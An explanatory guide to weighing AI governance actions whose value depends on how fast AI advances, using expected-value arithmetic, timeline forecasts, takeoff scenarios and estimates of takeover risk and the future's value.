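# How to prioritise governance actions whose value depends on the pace of AI progress

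## Why the pace of AI progress changes what an action is worth

The value of many efforts to make artificial intelligence (AI) turn out well for the world depends on how fast AI advances. This is especially true of governance actions, which are efforts to shape the laws, institutions, companies and norms around AI. An action that does a great deal of good if AI transforms the world in three years may do little if the change takes thirty, and the reverse is true of other actions. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so anyone choosing between such actions has to compare them across several possible paces.

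Someone might, for example, found an AI company to influence how the technology develops, or to earn money to give away. A company takes years to build, so it may come too late if AI advances quickly. But if it is already established when that happens, its shares may be worth a fortune.

Another is advocating rights for digital minds, which are AI systems that may have experiences or interests that count morally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists rights that societies might have to consider for them, including wages, property, the power to sue and protection from torture. The paper lists these under the heading "digital rights", a phrase that more often means people's rights online, such as privacy and free expression.

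The value of shaping space law depends on the pace of AI progress because rapid growth driven by AI could bring asteroid mining, and even the settlement of other star systems, much sooner than lawmakers now assume. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that grabbed unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority.

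Speed matters so much in governance because people and institutions do not speed up with technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the century after 1925 happens in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy, thinking no faster than he did in 1962, has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

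### Terms

The pace of AI progress covers two things: when transformative AI arrives, and how fast capabilities rise around that time.

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because it is defined by its effects, a system that lacked many human abilities could still qualify if it changed the world enough. The definition is also loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Karnofsky also offered a more detailed test, which AI would pass if, for instance, it could do most of the world's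 full-time jobs unaided at about the cost of human workers.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord sets a threshold for planning at the point when AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He argues that most plans need to produce results before that point, because events are likely to disrupt any plan that takes longer. The threshold is vague, but someone choosing a career or a grant needs only a rough idea of how many years are left.

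Timelines are a person's probabilities for when transformative AI arrives. Somebody with "short timelines" puts much of the probability on the next few years.

Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, can be fast or slow, and in principle a fast takeoff could come late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives two reasons to expect early arrival and fast takeoff to go together. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs or chip production, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. Second, if each further gain in intelligence is hard and expensive, transformative AI will arrive later and improve more slowly after it arrives. The word "pace" can therefore cover both, though someone who doubts the connection should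 treat arrival date and takeoff speed as separate questions.

Leverage is the expected impact of a unit of effort if a given scenario comes true, regardless of how likely that scenario is. An action's expected value is its average impact across all scenarios, weighted by each scenario's probability.

### Three links between an action and the pace

The most familiar reason is that an action's effect depends on the pace. Searching by hand for new drugs is worth less if AI is about to transform drug discovery, because the search makes a difference only until the AI arrives. Outreach to school pupils also loses value on short timelines, because the pupils need years to reach positions where they can help. By contrast, Forethought judges that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines. Agreeing rules for outer space now may also be worth more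 if progress is fast, because the sooner AI makes large-scale use of space possible, the more likely those rules are to still be in force.

The pace of AI progress also affects the resources behind an action: money, people, skills and knowledge. Investments in today's leading AI companies pay best if AI advances quickly. Over a longer period, another company may overtake them, or an "AI winter", a slump in progress and funding, may lower their valuations. Slow progress gives other resources more time to grow. Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. Ten more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.6 to 9.3. So a donor who holds AI shares may be richest if AI advances quickly, while a young researcher or a growing organisation will probably be able to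 contribute most if it advances slowly.

These two links are easy to confuse because both make an action look better or worse at a given pace. Asking what an extra dollar would do shows the difference. If AI advances quickly, a donor may have four times as much money and still find that each dollar achieves less, because there is too little time to hire people and start projects.

An action can also change the pace of AI progress. A new AI company may speed it up by adding research and competition, while rights for digital minds may slow it down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes welfare-based rights for AI systems among the regulations that could reduce peak rates of development, but notes that they would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they could give an advantage to countries that ignored them. Any one founder or campaigner probably has only a small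 effect on the worldwide pace, but that effect may still matter because it changes everything else that depends on the pace.

Founding an AI company involves all of these links. The founder's influence may matter more at one pace of progress than at another, their wealth rises and falls with the industry, and the company's research may change when advanced AI arrives.

### Expected value in two worlds

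The basic formula is a sum over scenarios:

Expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each scenario × value of the action in that scenario)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, which averages to 4 when weighted by the chance of each, so the walker should take the umbrella.

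Choosing between governance actions works the same way, with the pace of AI in place of the weather. Suppose AI advances either fast, with probability 0.3, or slowly, with probability 0.7. Action A is worth 10 if AI is fast and 1 if it is slow. Action B is worth 3 in both cases. These numbers are invented. An action's worth is how much better the world is with it than without it, measured on the same scale for both actions.

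| | Fast (0.3) | Slow (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Action B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Action A has the higher expected value, at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, even though B is the better action in the more likely world. Someone who planned only for the most likely pace would choose B and give up 0.7 units of expected value.

Which action is better depends on p, the probability that AI progress is fast. A has an expected value of 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and B has an expected value of 3. The probability of a scenario at which two actions have equal expected value is called the break-even probability, and here it is 2/9, or about 0.22. A is the better choice above it and B below it. Two people who put p at 0.3 and 0.6 should therefore both choose A despite disagreeing a good deal about AI, while two who put it at 0.20 and 0.25 should choose differently even though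 they nearly agree.

If action A is better when AI progress is fast and action B is better when it is slow, choosing between them requires an estimate of how much better each would be. The encyclopedia illustrates this by changing the numbers in its umbrella example while keeping the outcomes in the same order of preference. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking free in the sunshine 8. Leaving the umbrella at home averages 4.4, so it becomes the better choice.

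Ord's decision about writing a book illustrates the formula. A book needs about five years to have an impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth nothing in that case and its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline. A project that was much better than the alternatives can easily remain the best choice after a 20% discount.

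### Actions that shift the probabilities

In the umbrella example, the walker cannot change the weather. The standard theory calls rain and sunshine "states", meaning things outside the decision-maker's control, and its simple formula is safe to use when the choice does not shift their probabilities. An action that speeds up AI does shift the probabilities, so each action needs its own set. The calculation also has to count the value of the whole world, including the parts that the action affects only by changing the pace of AI progress.

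Suppose that, before anyone acts, the world is worth 80 if AI is fast and 100 if it is slow, for an expected value of 94. Action A still adds 10 if AI is fast and 1 if it is slow, but it now also raises the chance of fast AI from 0.30 to 0.31. The expected value with Action A is 0.31 × 90 + 0.69 × 101 = 97.59, a gain of 3.59, compared with 3.7 when the action did not affect the pace. Putting the new probability into the old sum would mistakenly give 0.31 × 10 + 0.69 × 1 = 3.79, and Action A would seem to have improved because it makes the world in which it is most useful more likely.

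The correction has this sign because the slow world was assumed to be better. If the fast world were better, speeding AI up would be a further benefit. People dispute which assumption is right, and an intermediate pace may be best. Forethought estimates that, if humans keep control, the future is worth most when AI research is fully automated around 2035, and less when this happens by 2027 or as late as 2045.

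### When two quantities move together

Estimates of impact often multiply two quantities, such as how much money a person will have and how much good each dollar will do. When both depend on the pace of AI progress, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer.

This example uses the same probabilities as before, 0.3 for fast AI progress and 0.7 for slow. A founder has 4 units of resources if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. Each unit has an effectiveness of 10 if progress is fast and 1 if it is slow. Multiplying the two gives an impact of 40 in the fast world and 1 in the slow one, so the founder's expected impact is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 1 = 12.7.

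Now take the averages first. Average resources are 1.9, average effectiveness is 3.7, and their product is 7.03. This is too low by 5.67, because it ignores the fact that the founder is rich in exactly the world where money does the most good. The gap is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

Average of the product = product of the averages + covariance

With only two scenarios, the covariance between resources and effectiveness is the product of the two probabilities, the difference in resources between the scenarios, and the difference in effectiveness. Here that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 3 × 9 = 5.67.

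The covariance can also be negative. Forethought expects that on short timelines a lack of skilled people will hold back work on AI risk more than a lack of money, since there will be little time to start projects or train researchers. Suppose, then, that effectiveness is 1 if AI is fast and 3 if it is slow, while resources stay at 4 and 1 and the rest of the example is unchanged. The expected impact is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3. The product of the averages is 4.56, which is now too high.

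Averages can mislead even when only one quantity is uncertain. A contributor to *Which questions can't we punt?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines strategy work with a 50% chance that others will later do more than 100 times as much of it, and a 50% chance that nobody will do appreciably more. Suppose the value of one person's contribution is inversely proportional to the total amount of work. Using the average total, about 50 times today's amount, puts the contribution at 2% of the value it would have if nobody else did more. Averaging its value across the two cases gives about 50%, nearly all of it from the case where nobody does appreciably more.

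A correlation with the pace of AI progress matters only through its effect on expected value, so doing well when AI is fast is not in itself a reason to choose an action or asset. An action worth 2 if AI is fast and nothing if it is slow is correlated with fast progress, but its expected value is 0.6, far below the 3 of action B, which has no correlation with the pace. Similarly, with the effectiveness of resources back at 10 if AI is fast and 1 if it is slow, a holding of 2 if fast and 0.5 if slow has an expected impact of 6.35, while a steady holding of 1.9 has 7.03. The first holding pays out slightly more in the fast world, where money does the most good, which adds 0.3 to its expected impact relative to the steady holding, but it pays out far less in the slow world, which takes away 0.98.

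## Stating how fast AI may advance as a set of probabilities

Calculating the expected value of a governance action requires a probability for each pace of AI progress. To get those probabilities, a planner chooses an event to forecast, spreads probability over the years in which it could happen, and groups the years into a few scenarios.

### Choosing the event

Forecasters who give different dates are often forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks several milestones on the way to transformative AI. One, the automated coder, arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two more. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would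 rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or expert-level AI for short, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Forecast dates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put his median (the date by which he thought an event as likely as not) at mid-2028 for the automated coder and 2030 for expert-level AI. People also disagree about the gap between milestones. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected automated coding sooner, and expert-level AI later, than Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters.

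Most governance work has to succeed before AI transforms the world, so transformative AI is usually the right event to forecast. But some actions have an earlier deadline. For example, a campaign for rules on automated AI research loses much of its value once companies have automated that research.

### A distribution instead of a year

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that forecasts should spread probability over many years because well-informed experts, drawing on different fields and methods, continue to disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that almost everyone who disagrees is wrong. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and formerly of the research group Epoch AI, had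 a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

Ord's other reason is that the experts' distributions are wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and as of March 2026 he thought 2028 was the most likely year for expert-level AI, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought notes that in a set of leading estimates Epoch AI summarised in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

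These distributions all peak in the near future and have a long tail. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, gives a reason for the peak. Much of AI's progress has come from companies buying far more chips, and they can sustain that growth for only a few more years. If transformative AI does not arrive by then, progress will probably slow, so the remaining probability is spread over decades.

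### What measurements of the pace show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress sped up around 2024, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon had begun to double about every 3.5 months, while IFP, an innovation policy think tank, gives a doubling time of roughly seven months. Eight more doublings would take two years and four months at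 the faster rate, and four years and eight months at the slower one.

It is less certain that progress sped up again in late 2025. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively credited about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Since the comparison period starts in 2024, this would be a second acceleration.

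The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests go into it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. IFP reports that Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that they no longer fit this pattern once Anthropic's internal models are added.

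Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by exactly how much. The case for a second acceleration is therefore fairly good for Anthropic and for tasks with easily checked answers, but much weaker for AI as a whole.

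Time horizon measurements are also unreliable because they depend heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's standard tasks, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The same AI's horizon could therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between the two kinds of task, which is between five and six doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is more than three years of progress.

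Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not give a date for the arrival of an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which is more closely related to automated coding but harder to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

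### The newest forecasts

METR's report sharply changed some forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Within a week of the report, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, and they put the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

The group used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. From METR's report, it worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the runs of its forecasting model that matched this figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing experiments pointed to July or September 2027, and one based on employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work pointed to mid-2028.

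This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from Anthropic and the last method relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusted. The work was also published in a hurry, with a warning about possible modelling errors. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 times, the case for 2027 is much weaker. In a simple METR forecast that IFP describes, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

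Recent forecasting records favour earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but they had passed that by July. AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress.

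This record exposes a weakness in Ord's argument, because averaging many expert views protects against one person's mistake but not against one that nearly all of them share. The same forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Their record is therefore a stronger reason to move forecasts of expert-level AI earlier than to do the same for transformative AI, which depends on effects in the world. Eighteen months is also a short test, and progress in that period was unusually fast, so forecasts of fast progress were bound to look good.

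Forecasts can change a lot in a few years. According to Forethought, the average forecast time until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans in every area) on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period. Only five years of that 45-year drop are due to time passing.

### Three scenarios

A full distribution is awkward to use in a decision because it requires estimating each action's value in every year. Three scenarios are usually enough: early (transformative AI before 2029), middle (2029 to 2036) and late (after 2036 or never).

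These dates nearly match American presidential terms, which Ord uses to summarise Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026. Ord reads the forecast as giving a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. Combining the middle two terms gives a split of 28/48/24.

Ord's figures allow a rough estimate for each scenario, although he does not divide his forecast this way. He gives about a 10% chance to the first three years, which end in early 2029. His median is 2038, so perhaps 45% of his probability falls before the end of 2036. Subtracting the first 10% leaves about 35% for the middle scenario, and the late one gets the remaining 55% or so.

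| View | Early (before 2029) | Middle (2029–2036) | Late (after 2036 or never) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Equal mix | 19% | 41.5% | 39.5% |
| Test case, November 2026 | 50% | 33% | 17% |

The equal mix of the two forecasts is a reasonable starting point for someone with no strong reason to trust either forecaster more. Giving Kokotajlo three-quarters of the weight would put the early scenario at 23.5%.

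The mix is approximate because Kokotajlo forecast expert-level AI and Ord forecast transformative AI. If transformative AI arrives a year after expert-level AI, the probability Kokotajlo gives to early transformative AI equals the probability he gives to expert-level AI before 2028, which is between 10% and 28%.

Kokotajlo's March figures are also out of date. The test case gives the early scenario 50%, which is the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's new range for expert-level AI before 2028. It splits the rest between the middle and late scenarios in the same two-to-one ratio as his March forecast. This is rough, because it ignores the extra year before 2029 and any delay between expert-level and transformative AI. It is meant to show whether a choice made with the equal mix would still hold given the newest evidence.

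The test case also assumes no deliberate slowdown, though one is a real possibility. Amodei has called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him while President Trump did not. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay transformative AI past 2028, the probability of the early scenario falls from 50% to 35%.

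### Takeoff speed as a second dimension

The three scenarios specify when transformative AI arrives, but not how fast capabilities rise around that time. Early arrival and a fast rise tend to go together, because AI that speeds up its own development could cause both. Ord says that if transformative AI arrived within two years, he would bet that a company had recklessly set off this kind of self-improvement.

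Some invented numbers show the connection. Suppose ten more advances separate today's AI from transformative AI, and the next one takes 12 months. Let s be the factor by which each advance speeds up research, and d the factor by which each advance is harder than the one before. Then

Months needed for advance n = 12 × (d/s)^(n − 1)

If s is 1.5 and d is 1, the second advance takes 8 months, the third takes 5.3, and all ten take about 35 months. The last five together take only about four months, so transformative AI arrives early and the takeoff is fast. If d is also 1.5, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra speed, so every advance takes 12 months. Capabilities never surge, and the ten advances take ten years.

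People who expect a fast takeoff think research will speed up more than it gets harder. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

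IFP points out, however, that even fully automated AI research might only keep progress on its current trend. AI companies may run short of data, and skill at problems with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. The measurements so far cannot settle this because they mostly cover checkable tasks.

Takeoff speed can be added to the scenarios by estimating the chance of a fast takeoff in each. Suppose it is 70% in the early scenario, 40% in the middle one and 20% in the late one. These figures are also invented. Applied to the equal mix, they give:

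| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 13.3% | 16.6% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Slow takeoff | 5.7% | 24.9% | 31.6% | 62.2% |

The early scenario has a 19% chance overall, but it makes up 35% of the fast-takeoff cases. The value of an action that matters mainly in a fast takeoff therefore depends more on AI arriving early than one may expect from the overall probability. For an action whose value does not depend on takeoff speed, the three scenario probabilities are enough.

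### Planning on one date, or on none

Planning for the median year is a common mistake, even with a good distribution. The median of the equal mix falls in the middle scenario, but a plan that works only in that scenario has a 58.5% chance of failing. Similarly, in Kokotajlo's March forecast, the most likely presidential term had only a 35% chance.

Another mistake is to respond to uncertainty by believing whichever forecast is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but acts as if it won't erupt because the experts also consider that credible. People choosing between actions face the same temptation. A founder who needs six years to build a company would like AI to arrive late, while an investor in AI shares would like it to arrive early. Writing down the probabilities before comparing the actions makes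 it harder to adjust them to support a preferred action.

Waiting for the experts to agree is no safer. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events arrive, when only hasty responses will be possible. On the AI Futures Project's blog, one of its forecasters expected another year of data to narrow the range somewhat, but warned that the range could also widen. If AI seems to be taking longer, the remaining probability spreads over more years. New evidence can still change the probabilities a great deal, as METR's report did, so a planner should act on the current ones and revise them when better evidence arrives.

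## Estimating how much an action can achieve at each pace

After assigning each scenario a probability, a planner needs to estimate the scenario's leverage, or how much their effort would help in it. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether their effort counts most if transformative AI arrives early or late.

Leverage excludes a scenario's probability, but it is easy to include it by accident. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is 30% in the early scenario, 10% in the middle one and 3% in the late one (invented figures). The equal mix of forecasts gives these scenarios probabilities of 19%, 41.5% and 39.5%, so the early scenario accounts for 52% of the total risk. That share already includes the 19%, so using it as a measure of leverage and then multiplying by 19% would count the probability twice.

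### Arguments for early scenarios

Each person's work on the risks of transformative AI will matter more if the AI arrives soon, when few others will have worked on them, than if it arrives after governments and philanthropists have had time to take an interest. The blog Multiplier makes this point in a summary of the views of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. It gives work three times as much leverage before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after that, though it took these numbers from a survey on a slightly different question.

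If each doubling of the total work on a problem does the same amount of good, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. A field that grows by 25% a year is six times as large after eight years, so an extra unit of work then achieves a sixth as much. But a donor whose investments also grew by 25% a year would have six times as much to give, so they would lose nothing by waiting. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for resources that do not grow, such as the working hours of an experienced researcher. It also assumes that interest in AI risk keeps rising. After a long slump in AI, the warnings may look discredited, and the field could be as small in 2040 as it is now.

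Early scenarios are also easier to predict. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, today's leading companies will probably build it with something like today's methods, under politicians who are already in office. Forethought adds that many people concerned about AI safety work at or with these companies, so the companies are more likely to adopt their ideas. If transformative AI arrives later, a government may run the leading project, or China may take the lead, and these people would have less influence.

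This helps most with plans that depend on such details, and less with something like a better whistleblower law, which may be useful whichever company leads. Knowing who the decision-makers are also helps little if they have already made the important decisions, and some decisions about how to build and control transformative AI will come well before it arrives.

Work aimed at an early scenario often keeps some of its value if AI arrives late. Forethought gives the example of research on urgent problems, which builds a community that can move on to other problems if there turns out to be more time. Work aimed at a late scenario, such as outreach to school pupils, usually transfers less well. There are exceptions. Research on the safety of current AI systems may be useless in 2045 if AI companies have switched to different methods. It is therefore better to estimate an action's value in every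 scenario than to label it a "short-timelines" or "long-timelines" action. (A related argument, that nobody can go back and do early work later, is about when to start and not about leverage.)

### Arguments for later scenarios

If advanced AI arrives later, a movement has more time to build up money, people and knowledge. Forethought accepts that the movement may also fade, drift from its values or lose its money, and suggests using a lower growth rate to account for this. As with the donor above, the key question is whether a person's resources grow faster than the field's.

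In later scenarios, funders may also be able to pay for research done by AI systems. Training human researchers takes years, but once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run many equally skilled copies of it. If takeoff is slow, AI systems may stay about as capable as people, and under human control, for a long time. Money could then buy far more safety research than it can today.

Forethought says that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because they would have time to move into more powerful offices. A senior official close to retirement can achieve more if AI arrives sooner. Two people with the same forecast may therefore be right to work on different scenarios.

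With more time, people should also understand the problem better. If AI research is fully automated in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gets another eight or eighteen years of science and philosophy. Some important risks are new to researchers. Forethought notes, for example, that people have publicly analysed AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years, so researchers may find better ways to help with another decade of work.

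A longer timeline may add less understanding than the number of extra years suggests. Today's researchers can already study systems much like transformative AI if it is two years away, but if it is twenty years away, they may be studying the wrong kind of system. They would then need some of the extra time to reach the understanding they would have had on the shorter timeline.

Some tasks also have to happen in sequence, and adding people does not speed them up much. Countries have to negotiate a treaty before they can ratify it, and ratify it before inspectors can start work. This is a good reason to estimate that a treaty campaign has little leverage in the early scenario, but it doesn't apply to actions that work quickly. For example, an employee who persuades an AI company to change how it tests its models may see results within weeks.

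Political conditions may also be better in a later scenario. An advocate who thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to regulate AI may expect more support from its successor, or from voters who have begun to lose their jobs to AI. But the next government could be more hostile, and a serious accident could change the politics within months. These arguments depend on the country and the proposal, and are little help in judging whether 2035 is better than 2045.

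### When higher risk means more leverage

The same model can support opposite conclusions about the higher risk in early scenarios. People often see it as a reason to work on those scenarios, since there is more risk to remove, while others see it as a reason to work on later ones, because the early scenarios may already be lost.

The odds of avoiding a takeover are the chance of avoiding it divided by the chance of failing to. Suppose a unit of effort always adds the same small amount to the logarithm of these odds. If p is the chance of avoiding a takeover, then

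Increase in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × increase in the log odds

Effort then has the largest effect when p is 50%. Effort that adds 0.1 to the log odds raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points, a 10% or 90% chance by about 0.9, and a 1% or 99% chance by about 0.1.

Which scenario offers more leverage depends on how large the risks are, so people who disagree about the risks can also disagree about the leverage. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 30% in the early scenario and 10% in the late one should think that effort does 2.3 times as much in the early scenario. If they instead put the risks at 95% and 60%, they should think that effort does five times as much in the late scenario.

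The pessimist's reasoning is often called "playing to your outs". The 2022 post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* took the phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by playing cautiously, and does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as if one of them will come. Similarly, someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance if AI arrives early may choose to work on the scenarios where it arrives late.

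The post warns against using this as an excuse to believe something comfortable, and says that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. Commenters raised a more serious problem. Nobody has a list of the ways AI could go well, whereas card players can know what is in their deck. The post was a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, and one commenter recalled his remark that a person can bet on an unlikely assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. If three independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%.

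A planner can avoid this problem by keeping the probabilities fixed and changing only the leverage. Someone who gives the early scenario a 19% chance but thinks it is nearly hopeless should keep the 19% and give the scenario low leverage. If they instead assumed that AI will arrive late, the mistake would also affect their other decisions, such as how to invest.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

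The arguments so far are mostly about how much a person can reduce the risk of AI takeover. Forethought points out in a rough research note of January 2026 that the value of reducing this risk also depends on how good the future would be without a takeover. Humans could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictatorship, or in a world that has settled on bad values.

The note therefore separates two kinds of impact. Takeover impact is the good done by lowering the chance of a takeover. Trajectory impact is the good done by improving the future in the cases where no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup. Let S be the chance of avoiding a takeover and V the value of the future if humanity does avoid one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). Then

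Takeover impact = increase in S × V

Trajectory impact = S × increase in V

Suppose S is 0.80 and V is 0.25. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Raising V by 0.01 is worth 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, about three times as much, although it may be much harder. For an action that does both, the simplest method is to subtract the old total from the new one, which gives 0.81 × 0.26 − 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.0106.

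Someone who can reduce takeover risk by the same amount in two scenarios has more leverage in the one where the future would be better if takeover were avoided. Someone who can instead improve that future by the same amount in both scenarios has more leverage in the one where takeover is less likely.

### How much the future is worth at each pace

To compare takeover impact across scenarios, Forethought estimated V for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. These roughly match the early, middle and late scenarios, although transformative AI may arrive some time after AI research is automated.

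In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company very likely develops advanced AI first, capabilities rise quickly, and there are no binding international agreements. By 2035, China may be ahead, and governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

The note assumes that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome. Reaching one requires avoiding several failures over roughly the next century. Fewer than 20 people might end up controlling almost all resources. A war or an engineered pandemic might cause lasting damage. The people in power might have values that would not lead to a good outcome even after careful reflection. People might also reflect badly, for instance by fixing their values too soon, or groups with different values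 might fail to reach good compromises.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, both estimated the chance of avoiding each of these failures. Each estimate assumes that humanity has avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above, so multiplying the four chances gives V.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Will: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
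| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future (V), as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this does not change the order of the three dates, but on her figures the future is then worth about 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, rather than the published 1.93 times.

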